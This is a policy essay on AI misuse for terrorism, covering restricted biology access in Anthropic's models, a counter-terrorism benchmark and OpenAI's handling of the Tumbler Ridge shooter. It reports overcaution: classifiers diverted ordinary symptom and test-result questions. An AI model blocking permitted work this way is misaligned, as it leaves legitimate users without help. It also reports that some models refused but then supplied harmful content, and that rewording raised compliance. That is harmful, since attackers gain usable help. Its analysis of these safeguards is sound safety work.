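Governments have set similar priorities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but doesn't list terrorism as a separate risk. A bill in the US Congress would require intelligence officials to assess terrorists' use of AI every year for six years, but would place no duties on AI companies.

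Heath wants regular exercises in which experts try to misuse models as terrorists would, a shared system for passing on intelligence about misuse, and permanent staff for the subject in government AI bodies. He tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic as a consultant and runs a start-up in the field, so he might benefit from some of these measures, which is a reason to treat his recommendations with caution. His description of the frameworks is easy to check.

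### Refusals and restricted access

Anthropic's Fable 5 is an example of strict limits on one subject. When the company released it in June 2026, the model automatically passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). At first this covered almost all of biology. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its tests suggested the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, and that it had expected the restrictions to frustrate legitimate users.

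Fable 5's classifiers, smaller AI systems that decide which requests to divert, had been diverting everyday questions about symptoms and test results on a large scale. In August Anthropic retrained them, which cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85 per cent in its own testing. Since the company says the new classifiers still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests, most of the earlier diversions were probably unnecessary. Even after the update, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still diverted, and Anthropic accepted that professional biologists and drug developers couldn't yet use Fable 5 for their work. Some overlap between legitimate and dangerous work is unavoidable, because scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

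Anthropic offers the same model under two sets of rules. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. Organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. In return, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps their data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, though some cybersecurity customers can keep existing zero-retention arrangements.

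On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2, which has stricter safeguards, scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3. The average scientist would therefore lose very little on such tasks by using Fable, but a virologist without access to Mythos would presumably lose much more.

Access rules mainly affect people without specialist training, and Righetti's model gives a rough idea of how much such rules could reduce attacks. In the AI scenario, expected attacks rise from 0.0081 to 0.0568 a year. Suppose vetting let every person with the relevant doctorate use the AI, including any dangerous ones, and kept everyone else from getting any help from it. Expected attacks would then rise only to 0.0142, which removes about seven-eighths of the increase.

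Limiting access to legitimate users would not stop an insider. If Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, he was working at the time for an Army laboratory that would easily have qualified as a legitimate user. The useful safeguard against insiders is to monitor users once they have access.

The calculation also assumes that nobody can get equally good help elsewhere. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, make this doubtful. Their developers can't monitor their use or recall them. A limit on a company's own model therefore protects only against misuse of abilities that open models still lack. If open models take a year to catch up, the limit delays access by a year, which could matter a lot if governments use that time to tighten controls on materials. The limit does almost nothing to prevent a knife attack, because a search engine or an old model provides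 enough help.

### What the CT-AI Benchmark measured

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published the Counter-Terrorism AI (CT-AI) Benchmark, built to show what general safety tests miss. The group gave 27 models almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses. It judged that about a third of the responses would give an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily provides. Models refused outright in 57 per cent of cases, and in another 15 per cent they began with a refusal but then supplied the content.

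Two of the 27 were open models with their safety controls removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. They raise the average only slightly. If every model answered the same number of prompts, the other 25 gave usable help about 28 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude and an open model called Falcon3 ranked safest. Apart from the two altered models, two from the French company Mistral ranked least safe.

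Refusals depended heavily on the weapon. Models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining guns. The low figure for knives is not very worrying, since a stabbing has few difficult steps. The figure for improvised chemical weapons is much harder to defend, because attackers such as the brothers in Sydney have struggled with these weapons. Models also complied with 17 per cent of requests worded one way and 42 per cent of those worded another way, although the technical content was identical.

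Each prompt in the benchmark was a single question, and a good answer to one question doesn't mean the person who asked could carry out an attack. In the Active Site trial, novices with AI did no better overall on the core laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. How useful an answer is also depends on what the attacker already knows. A detailed plan for a shooting may count as usable help even if the attacker would have gone ahead without it.

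Testing with single questions could also understate the danger, because real users can ask follow-up questions, and a model that gives a vague first answer may give a more useful second one. Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor, partly for this reason and partly because it tested only in English and covered only 26 of the 151 uses it has identified. But people who keep asking about violence give the company more chances to notice them and close their accounts, a safeguard that tests of separate answers can't measure.

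### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar eight months before she carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, when she was 18, she killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a staff member at the local secondary school, and shot herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that about 25 people were injured.

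Two weeks later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". According to The Peak, a Canadian newsletter that cited the Wall Street Journal, Van Rootselaar's conversations described several scenarios involving gun violence, and some employees who thought she meant it urged senior leaders to alert the police.

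The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT. She had a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. The provincial government told Global News that one of its representatives met company officials the day after the attack to discuss a possible Canadian office, and that nobody from OpenAI mentioned the evidence. The company asked for a police contact the day after the meeting. The people at the meeting may not have known about the account.

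In the letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for reporting users. Experts in mental health and behaviour now helped with difficult cases, and a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would consider telling the police. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. O'Leary promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. She did not say whether OpenAI had reviewed the accounts it had banned under the old criteria. If it changed the criteria before February, such a review might have alerted the police to Van Rootselaar in time.

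Sam Altman later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police, and the province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "grossly insufficient", as DW reported. Sharma (2026), the province's attorney general, said OpenAI had not matched its promises with meaningful action. She also referred to "explicit, flagged threats", which is hard to reconcile with the company's view that it saw no credible and imminent planning.

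Outsiders have struggled to obtain the conversations that would settle this. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the province's privacy commissioner asked for information in February, opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to hand over documents in September, and that OpenAI challenged the order in court. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* describes later disclosures. In December, *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (McQue, 2026) reported on court filings that contain quotations from the chats and the claim that OpenAI failed to alert the authorities despite internal warnings. Filings are written to support one side's case, but quotations from the chats are better evidence than the second-hand descriptions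 available earlier.

Canada's legal response is less definite than OpenAI's new criteria. Bill C-34, a federal bill introduced in June, would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. One advocate said its effectiveness depends heavily on the details (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). The details matter especially for reporting threats, because a general duty doesn't specify when a company should call the police. In September, Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone is accountable for what AI does (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*). Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it wasn't clear whether he meant the existing bill or a new one (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address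 AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

Nobody knows whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had eight months to act, but they might have spoken to her and found no grounds to do more. The case is still good evidence that a company can identify a future attacker from her conversations, and that deciding what to do next can matter more than detecting her.

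### False alarms and privacy

According to Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI explained its high threshold to reporters by saying that it tries not to over-report because a police visit can itself be distressing. With hundreds of millions of users, even a very accurate system will flag many people who would never hurt anyone, such as novelists, gamers and people who are briefly angry.

Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot in a year and 500 of them are planning an attack. An automated system catches 80 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else. It flags 400 planners and about 50,000 harmless people. Human reviewers then decide whom to report:

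| Reviewers' threshold | Planners reported | Harmless people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: keeps 75% of planners, 1% of the rest | 300 | 500 |
| Looser: keeps 90% of planners, 5% of the rest | 360 | 2,500 |

The looser threshold finds 60 more planners and sends the police to 2,000 more harmless people, or about 33 for each extra planner. Many people, though not all, would accept that to prevent school shootings. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could make the choice much easier or much harder. The example still shows that OpenAI's decision to loosen its criteria, even if it was right, probably sends the police to more harmless people.

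Everyone loses some privacy, including people who are never flagged, because a company has to scan what its users write to look for violent intent. People who have violent thoughts and want help might also stop confiding in a chatbot that could report them. That would be a loss if the chatbot would have talked some of them down or sent them to a doctor.

The main advantage of detection is that it doesn't depend on the weapon. It could have caught Van Rootselaar, who used guns, and it could catch someone who wants to make ricin. It probably works best on people who act alone and talk freely, and worst on organised groups, such as the Boko Haram factions whose leaders were trained to use AI. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer avoids it completely. But so far many attackers have used ordinary commercial chatbots, perhaps because they never considered that someone might read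 their conversations.

### Physical materials and DNA orders

Controls on materials, by contrast, work against people who never reveal their intentions and people who use open models, because advice is useless without the ingredients. European limits on chemicals used to make bombs are the most familiar example. For engineered viruses, the nearest equivalent is screening DNA synthesis orders.

Laboratories often order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. Companies that screen orders compare each one with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have agreed to do both. Screening is a fairly small burden on legitimate users, because most researchers never order anything that resembles a dangerous pathogen. Those who do may face delays and questions about their work.

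Screening DNA orders would have made no difference to most recorded attackers. Aum Shinrikyo, the Rajneeshees, the sender of the anthrax letters and the ricin plotters all worked with organisms, plants or chemicals they could get without ordering DNA. Screening matters for a threat that hasn't yet materialised, in which someone builds a virus from its genetic sequence. Even then it has gaps, because an insider may have a convincing reason for the order, some laboratories own machines that make DNA, and a voluntary system does little about suppliers that opt out. A rule that covers every supplier and every machine would be much more useful than one that covers most of them.

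Better AI makes controls on materials more valuable. In the earlier example, a plan with five steps, each with an even chance of working, succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. A control that halves the chance of getting the material lowers that chance of success by about 1.6 percentage points. If AI makes the other four steps certain, the same control lowers it by 25 points, from 50 per cent to 25. An AI company that worries about what people can learn from its models therefore has good reason to support screening by other firms.

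### Catastrophic weapons or ordinary attacks

Heath and Tech Against Terrorism say that companies neglect ordinary attacks, and the record supports them. The best-known attacks in which AI played a part involved guns, bombs, vehicles and knives. Nobody is known to have killed anyone with a biological weapon made with AI's help. Tech Against Terrorism wants companies to treat terrorism as a separate safety category, test models for it before release, and train them to refuse more than the most recognisable threats.

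The case for putting the strictest limits on catastrophic weapons is that refusals can prevent more harm there. Most adults already know how to attack people with a knife or a car, so a model that refuses to discuss such attacks prevents very little and gets in the way of many cooks, crime writers and worried parents with legitimate questions. But few people know how to make a dangerous virus, and a single success could kill more people than decades of ordinary terrorism. Anthropic used this argument to defend its broad block on biology, saying that misuse there could be catastrophic.

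How strong each case is depends on why attackers choose crude means.

| Why attackers choose crude means | Limits on help with hard methods | Detection of violent intent |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint: they can't manage anything harder | Prevent the most, because they leave a real obstacle in place | Useful, since long projects give more chances to notice |
| Preference: crude means serve them better | Matter only for the few who want the harder weapon | Reaches the majority, if they talk to a chatbot |
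| Reliability: they fear failure and arrest | Keep the harder method looking like a bad bet | Deters some, and drives others to unmonitored models |
| Attention: they copy what they have seen | Do little until a publicised success, then matter suddenly | Can catch imitators after a widely reported attack |

The constraint explanation gives the strongest support to strict limits on hard methods, and it is a fairly good fit for the few people who have tried to make biological weapons. If preference explains nearly everyone else's choice of crude means, neither limits on virology nor refusals to discuss rifles will change what those people do, but detecting their intentions might. The two sides are therefore less opposed than they sound, because their best arguments concern different attackers and different safeguards.

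They do conflict over moderately difficult methods. Home-made bombs, armed drones and improvised chemical weapons don't meet the companies' definition of catastrophic, yet lack of skill clearly holds some attackers back. A refusal can therefore prevent some attacks with little inconvenience to legitimate users, since few people have a legitimate need to make a bomb at home. The companies' models already refuse most requests about explosives. Tech Against Terrorism's best point is that the models don't refuse most requests about improvised chemical weapons, and the companies could fix this without weakening the limits on biology.

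Under the attention explanation, a model can do harm just by bringing a weapon to mind, so developers should also test what their models suggest to angry users, not only what the models refuse to tell them. Neither side emphasises this precaution.

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin question how much anyone should spend on either problem. They argue that the money and time a government devotes to AI-enabled terrorism are unavailable for other counterterrorism work, and that cyberattacks by hostile states or organised criminals may deserve more of both. Their argument mainly concerns hypothetical catastrophes, but it applies equally to the new government units that Heath proposes for terrorism. It applies less to AI companies, because money they didn't spend on classifiers probably wouldn't go to policing.

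When companies restrict their models, much of the loss falls on users. If a block on virology delays a vaccine by a year, people may die because of the safeguard, and nobody will be able to identify them. This is a good reason to offer vetted access and build more precise classifiers, but a weaker reason to drop the limits, because verified researchers can still use the stronger model. The equivalent harm from reporting users to the police would be easier to judge if companies published how many users they report and how many of those turn out to be dangerous. Publishing those two numbers would be a good start on the transparency about police reports that O'Leary promised.
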